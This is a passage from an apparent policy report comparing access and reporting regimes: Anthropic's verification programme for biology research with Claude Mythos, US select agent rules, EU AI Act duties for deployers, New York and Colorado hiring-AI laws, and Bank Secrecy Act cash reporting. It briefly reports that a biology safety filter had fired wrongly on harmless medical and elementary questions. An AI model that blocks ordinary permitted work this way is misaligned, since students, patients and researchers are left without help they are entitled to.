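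The Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to fix this. It gives approved professionals access to Claude Mythos with safeguards designed for research, while keeping the restrictions on other subjects. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by 27 August. In September, Mythos was still limited to US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. By 9 November, Anthropic had expanded the programme and was inviting applications from biomedical research organisations, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Those announcements describe whom the programme is for but include nothing like the detailed lists of evidence that Anthropic publishes for security firms.

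Being denied access to these tools could be expensive for a drug laboratory. Many medicines work by binding to a target in the body, and Anthropic reports that nearly half of the binders Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Anthropic chose the targets, but if the advantage holds for others, a laboratory without access would have to test roughly three to five times as many candidates for each success. The saving over a whole project would be smaller, because finding a binder is only an early step towards a drug.

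Some of the obstruction can be removed without vetting users. After Anthropic improved Fable's biology filter, it fired 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions, so students and patients benefited without having to fill in a form. Better filters may help less with research-level work. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that filtering suits biology poorly because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. They propose three tiers of customer checks modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. If they are right, it makes sense to check who the scientist is as well as what sequence they are working with, and the blocks on weapons-related output that remain after vetting will mostly catch requests already recognisable as dangerous.

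### How the select agent rules grew

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. Congress responded with a 1996 law, and from 1997 laboratories that sent or received certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Laboratories that stored agents such as anthrax but did not transfer them did not have to register.

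In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax that killed five people. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, barred certain people from possessing select agents, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction or a past committal to a mental institution. It also barred nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they were permanent residents. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended registration to possession and use, and required the FBI to screen individuals. The Department of Agriculture shares regulation with the CDC and covers threats to animals and plants.

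A postdoctoral researcher who joins a plague laboratory must send the FBI a form and her fingerprints for a security risk assessment. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and other records for anything that disqualifies her. Approval lasts at most three years. Until she is approved, she can work around the bacteria only if the laboratory escorts and supervises her so that she has no access to them.

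Her laboratory must also appoint a responsible official, write plans for security and accidents, train its staff, and keep an inventory of stored agents and records of who entered the rooms. Federal inspectors check these records and may arrive unannounced. If a vial goes missing, the laboratory must report it immediately. Civil penalties can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, and possessing an agent without registration is a crime.

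The government expanded the rules again in 2012, putting the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, in a group called Tier 1. Laboratories must now judge whether each person is suitable before allowing access to these agents, and keep assessing them afterwards. They must also give staff a way to report worrying behaviour by colleagues, or problems of their own. OpenAI's insider controls resemble the 2012 rules more than the original ones.

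Fear of insiders had a basis in the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI concluded were sent by Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory who died before any trial. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a check of the sender's employer, publications and reasons for needing anthrax would have found nothing wrong.

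Obeying the reporting duty turned out to be risky. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials were missing. The FBI investigated him, and prosecutors added charges that had little to do with the vials. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI but convicted him on 47 counts, most of them about research contracts and three about a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. He was sentenced to two years in prison. The risk with OpenAI is smaller, but a laboratory that reports its own mistake within 24 hours still gives the company a reason to suspend it.

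The list of agents can also shrink. The agencies must review it at least every two years, and their latest revision removed several species of Brucella, bacteria that mainly infect livestock.

### What happened to research

Beatrice Dias and three colleagues tried to measure the effect of the 2001 and 2002 laws in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by comparing the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. They used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control. They counted papers, authors and newcomers, traced which institutions published together, and divided the number of papers by the research money awarded.

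The field grew by most of these measures. After 2002, more people published more papers, and more institutions worked together. Contrary to the authors' expectations, a few large centres did not become gatekeepers. Work with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but fell for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which is odd if the rules on possession were the direct cause.

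Two results were worse. Authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen among the *Klebsiella* researchers. The cost of research, measured as funding per paper, rose roughly two- to fivefold.

The laws probably account for only part of this very large drop. Biodefence funding increased enormously after the letters, and recipients tend to spend such sudden funding on buildings and equipment first. Some of it also went into developing vaccines and drugs, where the goal is a product rather than a paper. Researchers new to a field also need time to publish. The control group helps account for changes that affected all of microbiology, but *Klebsiella* researchers did not receive a comparable increase in funding. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the rules from the diminishing returns on a much larger budget. Its count of papers also gives a breakthrough and a minor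 result equal weight.

The higher turnover is perhaps better evidence of a burden, because extra money should have made people stay. But some may have come for a grant and left when it ended.

Other evidence suggests harms that a count of papers would not measure. Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale described in 2010 how some laboratories had destroyed collections of microbes in response to the rules. A destroyed strain may be impossible to replace, and nobody will know which papers it would have led to. The 2010 study was also too early to cover the Tier 1 requirements.

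There is no good measure of the rules' benefits. No one is known to have repeated the 2001 anthrax attack with material from a registered laboratory, but such attacks were extremely rare before the rules too. Vetting people also did little to prevent technical mistakes. It emerged in 2015 that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had for years been shipping live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed.

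### A freezer and a network

A hosted AI model is easier to control than a stored pathogen. The provider can see each request and cut off a user in seconds, whereas an inspector who visits a plague laboratory relies on what its staff chose to record. This is a reason to require less vetting before granting access to a model, since a biologist's background matters less when the provider monitors her use than when she could take a pathogen sample home.

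The monitoring is also far more intrusive than the background checks in one way, because a provider that stores prompts can read a researcher's half-formed hypotheses. The FBI learns a good deal about her past but does not see these ideas. An AI scheme that copied the background checks and kept the monitoring would intrude on her privacy in both ways.

Downloaded models are closer to pathogens, because people can make more of either. In 2009 a National Research Council committee advised against requiring laboratories to count vials, since a thief could take a tiny amount of bacteria and grow more without changing the count. The committee preferred to control who had access. The same reasoning supports NTI's stricter checks for downloads, but it also shows their limit. If one approved user leaks the weights, others can get them without being checked, and no inventory would reveal the leak.

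The biggest difference is how much harmless work each rule covers. The select agent list names particular organisms and excludes many weakened strains, so a scientist who studies yeast never deals with it. Only a few hundred American laboratories have to register. A general model helps with research on both yeast and plague, as well as with administrative work, and a provider has to use the requests to tell these apart. If the provider applies its rule to all "professional biology", it includes a huge number of people who have never needed a security check. Many work in groups too small to have a compliance officer, so the fixed cost of an insider-threat plan is much higher per scientist.

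Controls on data might affect fewer people. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter limits on the sensitive biological data used to train AI, according to Axios, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses a similar proposal in *Science* alongside the NTI framework. A model trained without the most dangerous data might need fewer checks on its users. But this works only for data that is not already public, and scientists who need the restricted data would still have to apply for it.

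A researcher who fails the FBI's assessment can appeal, and published regulations list the grounds for disqualification. OpenAI's access terms give no comparable right to a laboratory it turns away, though the decision may matter just as much to the laboratory's work. The laboratory can try another provider, whereas a plague researcher without federal approval has no alternative. Trying another provider will help less if the leading providers all adopt similar checks, or if the federal government helps decide whom they admit.

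## Legal duties on organisations that use AI to judge people

Laws on AI in hiring and lending address the risk that an organisation will use fairly ordinary software to treat people unfairly, whereas biologists and security testers face checks because of what they might do with a dangerous capability. The legal duty depends on what the AI is used for, regardless of how capable it is. It mainly protects job applicants and borrowers, who did not choose the software and may never learn that it exists.

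The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind. It classifies systems as "high-risk" based on how people use them. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. A listed tool can fall outside the category if it performs only a minor task, such as converting CVs into a standard format, unless it profiles people.

### An employer under Article 26

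Article 26 contains most of the duties for organisational users, which the Act calls deployers. These duties start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Employers can already plan for them, because EU lawmakers postponed the date without changing the wording. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the full text.

Suppose a furniture retailer in Utrecht receives 2,000 applications for 40 warehouse jobs. A vendor's program ranks the applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 200 CVs and decides whom to invite.

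Before the retailer starts using the program, it must tell its workers' representatives and any affected workers, such as warehouse staff who apply for promotion through the same system, that it will do so. It must also tell outside applicants that it is using the program on them, even though a person makes the final choice. Article 26 does not require it to reveal anyone's score or explain the ranking.

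The retailer must follow the vendor's instructions. If the vendor warns in the manual that nobody has tested the program on CVs in Polish, the recruiter should take those CVs out and read them herself. This gives the vendor a lot of influence over how much its customers have to do. If the instructions are vague, the retailer has little to follow. A defensive vendor can also fill the manual with warnings and later blame a customer who ignored one.

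The retailer must also assign oversight to someone with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Reading all 2,000 CVs at three minutes each would take 100 hours, while reading only the top 200 would take ten. But most of the applicants whom the program has wrongly marked down are among the other 1,800, whom the recruiter never sees. She would probably catch more mistakes if she read 150 from the top and 50 at random from the rest. Article 26 does not specifically require this, although the vendor's instructions might.

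Suppose the recruiter notices that hardly anyone who took parental leave reaches the top 200. The retailer must stop using the program if it has reason to think that the program endangers people's rights even when she follows the instructions. It must also inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act) without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the vendor and then to the importer or distributor and the regulator. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination probably qualifies.

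Neither Article 26 nor OpenAI's cybersecurity addendum has a safe harbour for prompt reporting. The retailer's report could help a rejected applicant sue the retailer. But keeping quiet is also risky, because a breach of Article 26 can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The retailer must keep the program's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. If the vendor hosts the program and holds the logs, the retailer may have no logs to keep.

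Some deployers have lighter or heavier duties. A bank meets the monitoring duty if it complies with the governance rules in financial services law. Police forces that use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours. They must also document each use and report to two regulators every year.

An employer that asks a general chatbot to rank CVs could take on more legal responsibility than one that buys specialist recruitment software. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of that system. The employer would then owe the much longer list of provider duties, including technical documentation and risk management. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help, unless it had clearly specified that customers must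 not turn its product into a high-risk system.

### Who must assess the impact on rights

The retailer does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, that duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses the same program as the retailer to screen nurses would have to do one.

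Before first using the system, the hospital would describe:

- how it will use the program, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the program is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how staff will oversee the program
- what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The organisation must then send the results to the regulator, and update the assessment if the facts change. Article 27 does not require it to publish the assessment. Since July 2026 it has been able to reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law may already require, which seems sensible.

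The distinction between employers is harder to defend. A bank must assess the program that scores its borrowers but not the one that screens its job applicants. Job applicants can apply elsewhere, whereas people often have only one local hospital or benefits office, and perhaps this was lawmakers' reason. But if twenty retailers buy the same ranking program, an applicant ranked low at one will probably do badly at the other nineteen.

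### Which EU duties apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and the other uses in the Act's Annex III. Guides to the Act disagree about whether these duties began in August. The regulation entered into force only on 27 July, so anything written earlier in the year may well give the old date. Part of the confusion is that 2 August 2026 remains the Act's general starting date, and many of its other rules did begin then.

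The position for organisational users in early December 2026 is as follows:

- Since February 2025 they have had to avoid banned practices. One is emotion recognition in the workplace, so the retailer may not use software that judges an applicant's mood in a video interview.
- They have also had to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, which used to require them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.
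- Since August 2026 they have had to label deepfakes and tell people when they use certain biometric systems on them.
- Since 2 December 2026 they may not use AI to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- Articles 26 and 27 do not yet apply. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only those based on high-risk systems. Lawmakers did not postpone it, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk have not started, so an applicant who relied on it today would probably fail. She could still use discrimination law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts important decisions that software makes alone.

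The duties may not apply to the retailer even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of a high-risk system already on the market by then only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, if one unit was sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. So a retailer that buys a ranking program in 2029 could have no duties under Article 26 if the vendor first sold it in 2026 and has not changed the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline.

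This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major redesigns. Software companies revise their products constantly, so the exemption may not last long. But it isn't clear how much change counts as significant. People could reasonably disagree about whether a vendor has made a significant change if it only replaces the language model inside its program with a newer one.

EU lawmakers justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and national regulators. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards were late. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one relevant standard had appeared by the time of the update. This justified giving vendors more time, and the parts of Article 26 that depend on vendors' instructions had to be delayed too. But late standards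 are a poor reason to delay the duty to tell applicants about the software, since an employer can add a sentence to a job advertisement without a technical standard.

Unlike critics of the delay who want stricter rules, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding for high-risk systems and the changes mostly cosmetic. On that view, the EU has postponed the duties without deciding which are worth having. The Omnibus does at least require the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, which could clarify some of the vaguer points before employers have to comply.

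### New York City's bias audits

Article 26 requires an employer to watch for problems, but not to measure whether its software favours one group over another. New York City's Local Law 144 does require this measurement, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. They may not use the tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use it, and must have no financial interest in the vendor or the employer. A vendor can commission one audit and share it with its customers, but each employer must still make sure a valid audit exists.

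The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Take 1,000 invented applicants, all of them either Black or white:

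| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 250 | 100 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 250 | 90 | 36% | 0.90 |
| White women | 250 | 90 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 250 | 65 | 26% | 0.65 |

The tool selects 38% of all men and 31% of all women, so the ratio for women is 0.82. The ratio for Black applicants as a whole is also 0.82. Both are above 0.8, the threshold US agencies have used since 1978 as a rule of thumb to spot possible discrimination. But the tool selects Black women at 65% of the rate for white men, which can be seen only when the results are broken down by sex and race together.

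Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit finds an impact ratio of 0.65 may keep using the tool, although it could still lose a case under ordinary discrimination law. The employer must publish on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants the audit covered, the selection rates and impact ratios for each category, and the date it began using the tool.

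Employers must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess and explain how to request an alternative process, though the employer does not have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

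### Why so few employers published anything

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked how employers had responded. They had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found 13 notices and 18 audit reports, which means fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

The study could not establish whether the other 373 were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions, and does not have to disclose its decision. An employer whose recruiters look at every CV could reason that the tool's ranking counts for no more than experience does, and publish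 nothing. Outsiders cannot tell this employer from one that uses no such tool, or one that uses a tool and ignores the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, but the published audits probably overrepresent good results, because employers with bad results have an obvious reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. Most of these tools may still be fair by that measure.

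In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit concluding that the department's enforcement was ineffective. The department relied largely on complaints, and had received two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to 311, the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

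Relying on complaints makes little sense for this law, because when an employer breaks it by staying silent, applicants don't learn that they have anything to complain about. The department agreed with most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more active investigation. These changes should help with employers that the law clearly covers. For employers that have decided the law doesn't cover them, the department would need to ask how recruiters actually use the scores, and the employers would need to have kept some record of that use.

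### Colorado replaces its act before it starts

Colorado planned to require much more than New York does of organisations that use AI. Its 2024 AI Act would have made them take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, assess each system's impact every year, and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general. They would also have needed a risk-management programme, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

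None of this took effect. Legislators first postponed the start from February to June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in court, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the attorney general also did not want to enforce it that summer. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which Morrison Foerster (2026) calls a lighter-touch regime.

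The law replacing the Colorado AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says xAI's case could delay it. The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the new duties.

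| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessments | Required, with exceptions for some small users | Not required |
| Notice that the technology is in use | Required | Required |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Plain-language description within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
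| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

Users of the technology must also keep records for three years that show they complied.

The cuts fell mostly on the organisation's internal work, while the individual's rights largely survived. A rejected applicant can still correct a wrong date in her file and ask a person to look again, but she cannot see that the software rejects women more often than men, because she knows only about her own case. The employer would have had to look for that pattern under the duties that DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) and other law firms describe as gone.

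Still, there are reasons to support the cuts. Impact assessments cost money, and Ball and Ramakrishnan objected to use-based rules on the grounds that such costs discourage organisations from adopting useful technology. New York's experience also suggests that a demanding duty achieves little if employers can decide that it does not apply to them. A short explanation that applicants receive may be more useful than a long assessment that goes unread.

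Neither privacy advocates nor businesses are satisfied with the result. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objects that many industries likely to use the technology are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. In October it joined two consumer groups in asking for stronger rules under the new act (EPIC). Businesses complain about the timetable, since the detailed rules were still in draft that month. The attorney general's office offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied that such a statement is not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The complaint is fair, because a firm cannot easily plan around a regulator's promise of restraint.

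California's rules start on the same day as Colorado's but cover different tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules cover only technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if she understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. Colorado's rules cover a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor affecting the outcome.

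If the Utrecht retailer opened warehouses in Colorado and California, Colorado's act would cover its whole ranking process. California's rules would probably cover the 1,800 applicants whose CVs nobody reads, because for them the ranking is the decision, but not the 200 whose CVs the recruiter reads. The retailer would have to give those 1,800 a detailed notice beforehand and, on request, explain how the program had used their information. California normally also requires an opt-out or a human appeal, but not for hiring tools that only assess ability and do not unlawfully discriminate. The retailer cannot know in advance which applicants will reach the top 200, so it could reasonably give everyone the same notice.

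### Logs and data protection

Anyone who wants to check these decisions later needs a record of them, but the GDPR allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it.

The Dutch data protection authority treats four weeks after a hiring round as the usual limit for keeping a rejected applicant's data without consent. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require organisations to keep logs for at least six months, except where other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR sets no fixed period. It allows storage for as long as a legitimate purpose requires, and complying with Article 26 is arguably such a purpose, so neither law alone settles how long an organisation should keep logs containing a rejected applicant's data.

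The retailer should probably keep the log separate from the CVs. It could delete names and CVs after four weeks, but keep a log for six months with a code for each applicant, the version of the program, the applicant's rank and whether the recruiter overruled that rank. The coded log may still be personal data, but it would reveal much less if it leaked. If the retailer had built its own screening program on a model with zero data retention, it would have to create this log itself, because the model's provider would not keep one.

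Deleting CVs protects applicants' privacy but also removes the evidence they would need for a complaint. If an applicant asks in the third month why she was rejected, the log will show that she ranked 1,650th, but without her CV nobody can rerun the program or find out what lowered her ranking. The retailer could ask rejected applicants for consent to keep their files longer, which Dutch practice allows. Many would not reply, since they have no reason yet to suspect anything.

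Testing for bias raises the same problem with more sensitive data. To calculate New York's ratios, an auditor needs to know applicants' race, which the GDPR protects as a special category. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows but does not require deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

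Deployers also may not give "other parties" access to this data, which seems to rule out sharing it with an independent auditor of the kind New York requires. The Utrecht retailer could have an outsider compare its selection rates for men and women, because sex is not a special category. For ethnicity, it would have to calculate the rates itself and then delete the data that anyone else would need to check them.

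## How reporting duties grow, from banking to computing and AI

European employers will eventually have to log what their screening software does and report serious incidents. How burdensome such a duty becomes depends partly on what happens after lawmakers pass it. The longest record of a reporting duty comes from the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, under which American banks have reported on their customers for more than fifty years. The act also shaped the know-your-customer checks that AI providers now use.

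### More reports, on more people

The act left the reporting threshold to the Treasury, which in 1972 required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The bank must file a currency transaction report, called a cash report here, even if nothing about the transaction looks suspicious. The report gives the name, address and taxpayer number of the person who brought or withdrew the cash, and it now goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau.

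Congress and the Treasury later added to the duty, usually because they had found a real gap. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, traces many of the changes. The main ones were these:

- People avoided reports by splitting their deposits. Congress made that a crime in 1986, and in 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up each person's cash transactions over a day.
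- In 1992 Congress authorised suspicious activity reports, which a bank files when it suspects a crime, typically one involving $5,000 or more. The same law forbade the bank to tell the customer and protected it from lawsuits over the report.
- After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act made banks verify the identity of anyone who opens an account.
- When electronic filing became compulsory in 2013, the cash report had new fields for details such as gender and industry. It has 57 fields in all.

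Casinos, money transmitters and many other businesses also came under the rules.

If a U.S. laundromat owner deposits $10,400 in cash on Tuesday, her bank files a cash report, and probably nobody ever looks at it. If she instead deposits $6,000 on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday to avoid the report, she commits a federal crime, even though she earned the money honestly. A bank that notices should file a suspicious activity report and is not allowed to warn her.

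Bank staff told GAO that some customers who seem uncomfortable giving their details cancel or split large transactions. The rule against evasion makes a wish for privacy look like guilt. Similarly, a researcher who rewords a harmless question after an AI system wrongly blocks it can leave much the same trail as an attacker trying different wordings until one works.

### How many reports does anyone read?

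Financial institutions filed 21.5 million cash reports, or nearly 59,000 a day, and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

GAO found that institutions filed about 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023, and that by the end of that period law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. Even among the 2014 reports, agencies had opened only 7.6% after nine years. Some agencies also download the reports to their own systems. With those systems included, GAO found that agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023.

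These figures only roughly measure how much the reports are used. An investigator can read the main details on a results page without opening the report, which makes the count too low. But a bulk download counts as opening up to 5,000 reports, whether or not anybody reads them.

Some reports are much more useful than others. In 2023, agencies opened nearly 10% of the reports that money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, had filed over five years. They opened 1.5% of ten years of reports involving gas stations, which take in a lot of cash in the normal course of business.

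A report can be valuable even if nobody is likely to open it, because investigators mostly search the database once they have a suspect, and a bank cannot know in advance whose name they will look for. But FinCEN's estimates imply that each report costs about $3.40, which comes to $73 million a year at the current volume. Some bank and credit union representatives thought that was far too low and gave GAO figures from $10 to $81 per report, which would put the annual total between $215 million and $1.7 billion.

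Customers also lose some privacy, including those who stay below the reporting threshold. One large bank told GAO that it records who is handling the cash in transactions of $500 or more, in case that person's transactions total more than $10,000 by the end of the day.

### What $10,000 is worth now

The line was $10,000 in 1972 and is still $10,000. The US consumer price index stood at 337.5 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The monthly figures for 1972 in the bureau's *Historical Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* average 41.8. So the original line, in today's money, is:

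$10,000 × 337.5 ÷ 41.8 ≈ $80,700

Today, $10,000 buys what about $1,240 bought in 1972. Anthony, of the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that $10,000 would once have paid for two Corvettes. It might now pay for one used family car.

Because the $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not risen with inflation, it can now cover people who sell a used car for cash, a change Congress never voted for. GAO calculates that if the Treasury had raised the threshold with prices, institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports in every year from 2014 to 2023. Better software has also added to the number of reports by finding more sets of transactions that add up to $10,000, while the shift from cash to cards has probably held the number down.

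Inflation explains much less of the growth in suspicious activity reports than in cash reports. The $5,000 threshold for banks to file suspicious activity reports dates from 1996 and would be about $10,800 today if adjusted for inflation. Yet according to an earlier GAO report, doubling it would have cut the number of these reports in 2018 by only 21%, whereas doubling the threshold for cash reports would have cut those by 65%. Suspicious activity reports also grew faster between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, by about 12%, compared with about 4% for cash reports.

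A more likely reason is that lopsided penalties encourage compliance officers to file when they are unsure. A needless report takes a little staff time, and the law protects the bank if the customer sues, but missing a money launderer can lead to an enormous fine. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank.

The same caution keeps banks from using the exemptions that Congress ordered in 1994, so the exemptions do little for customers. A bank can stop reporting on certain regular business customers, but large and regional banks told GAO that exempting a customer takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than filing the reports.

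GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) concluded that the number of cash reports could and should fall. GAO recommended the same thing in 2024, and FinCEN agreed. MLex reported that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, has since told lawmakers that the reporting thresholds are under discussion "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership", but FinCEN left them out of a related rule proposal.

### Do the reports solve crimes?

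The investigators who use cash reports mostly want to keep them. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of law enforcement agencies considered the reports important to investigations or prosecutions, and 76% thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime.

The IRS's criminal investigators have published the most detailed defence. In the 2025 fiscal year, they searched the reports in 94% of their cases, and almost 89% of their investigations had at least one filing linked to the main subject (IRS, 2026). Nearly half of the investigations they opened involved a subject with a cash report under $20,000. Raising the reporting threshold to $20,000 would therefore remove many records that appear in investigations.

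But a link between a report and a suspect doesn't show that the report helped. A restaurant owner under investigation for tax fraud would probably have cash reports on file whether or not she was guilty. The IRS figures also include no comparison with similar people who weren't investigated.

The share of cases that began with a report is more telling. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of the IRS's new criminal investigations began this way. About nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report, so cash reports started roughly 1% of all new investigations.

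An estimated 90% of agencies also told GAO that they could have used suspicious activity reports instead of cash reports, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. Many officials said the two kinds of report work together, because criminals who know about the $10,000 threshold split their deposits to stay under it, and banks then report the splitting. That is plausible, and counting unread cash reports wouldn't capture this benefit. Even so, the evidence for reports based on suspicion is much stronger than the evidence for collecting 21.5 million cash reports at the threshold set in 1972.

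### Growth and retreat since 2024

A reporting duty can also shrink quickly. Under a law Congress passed in 2021, millions of small US companies had to tell FinCEN who owned them, starting in January 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted US companies, and it made the exemption final in August 2026, leaving only a narrower duty on foreign ones. Several states have sued to challenge the exemption. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they also want the court to stop FinCEN from deleting the information companies have already reported.

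Regulators retreated twice more in November 2026. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to make institutions keep records of some cross-border transfers from $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The threshold stays at $3,000. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the plan had been pending for six years. Ten days later, FinCEN proposed to stop requiring banks and brokers to recheck a company's owners each time it opens another account. FinCEN estimates that companies and other legal entities open about 5.46 million such accounts a year, according to *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026).

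Meanwhile, FinCEN expanded cash reporting near the Mexican border. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in certain areas to report cash transactions above $200. It raised the threshold to $1,000 that September, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025). The latest order covers parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico and expires on 1 March 2027, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026).

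Courts have also limited the expansion, and The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) reports one such ruling. But FinCEN has issued a similar order in Minnesota, and an executive order has pushed banks to collect more customer data. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Data Collection Push Signals New Era For Bank Compliance* thought both might be part of a wider shift.

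Most of the reporting duties that shrank were new, had never taken effect, or made banks repeat a check. The old cash report has survived. By the time GAO counted how few of the reports investigators opened, hundreds of agencies had come to rely on having all of them. AI users who want a duty reduced would probably do better to say so in its first year or two.

### Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

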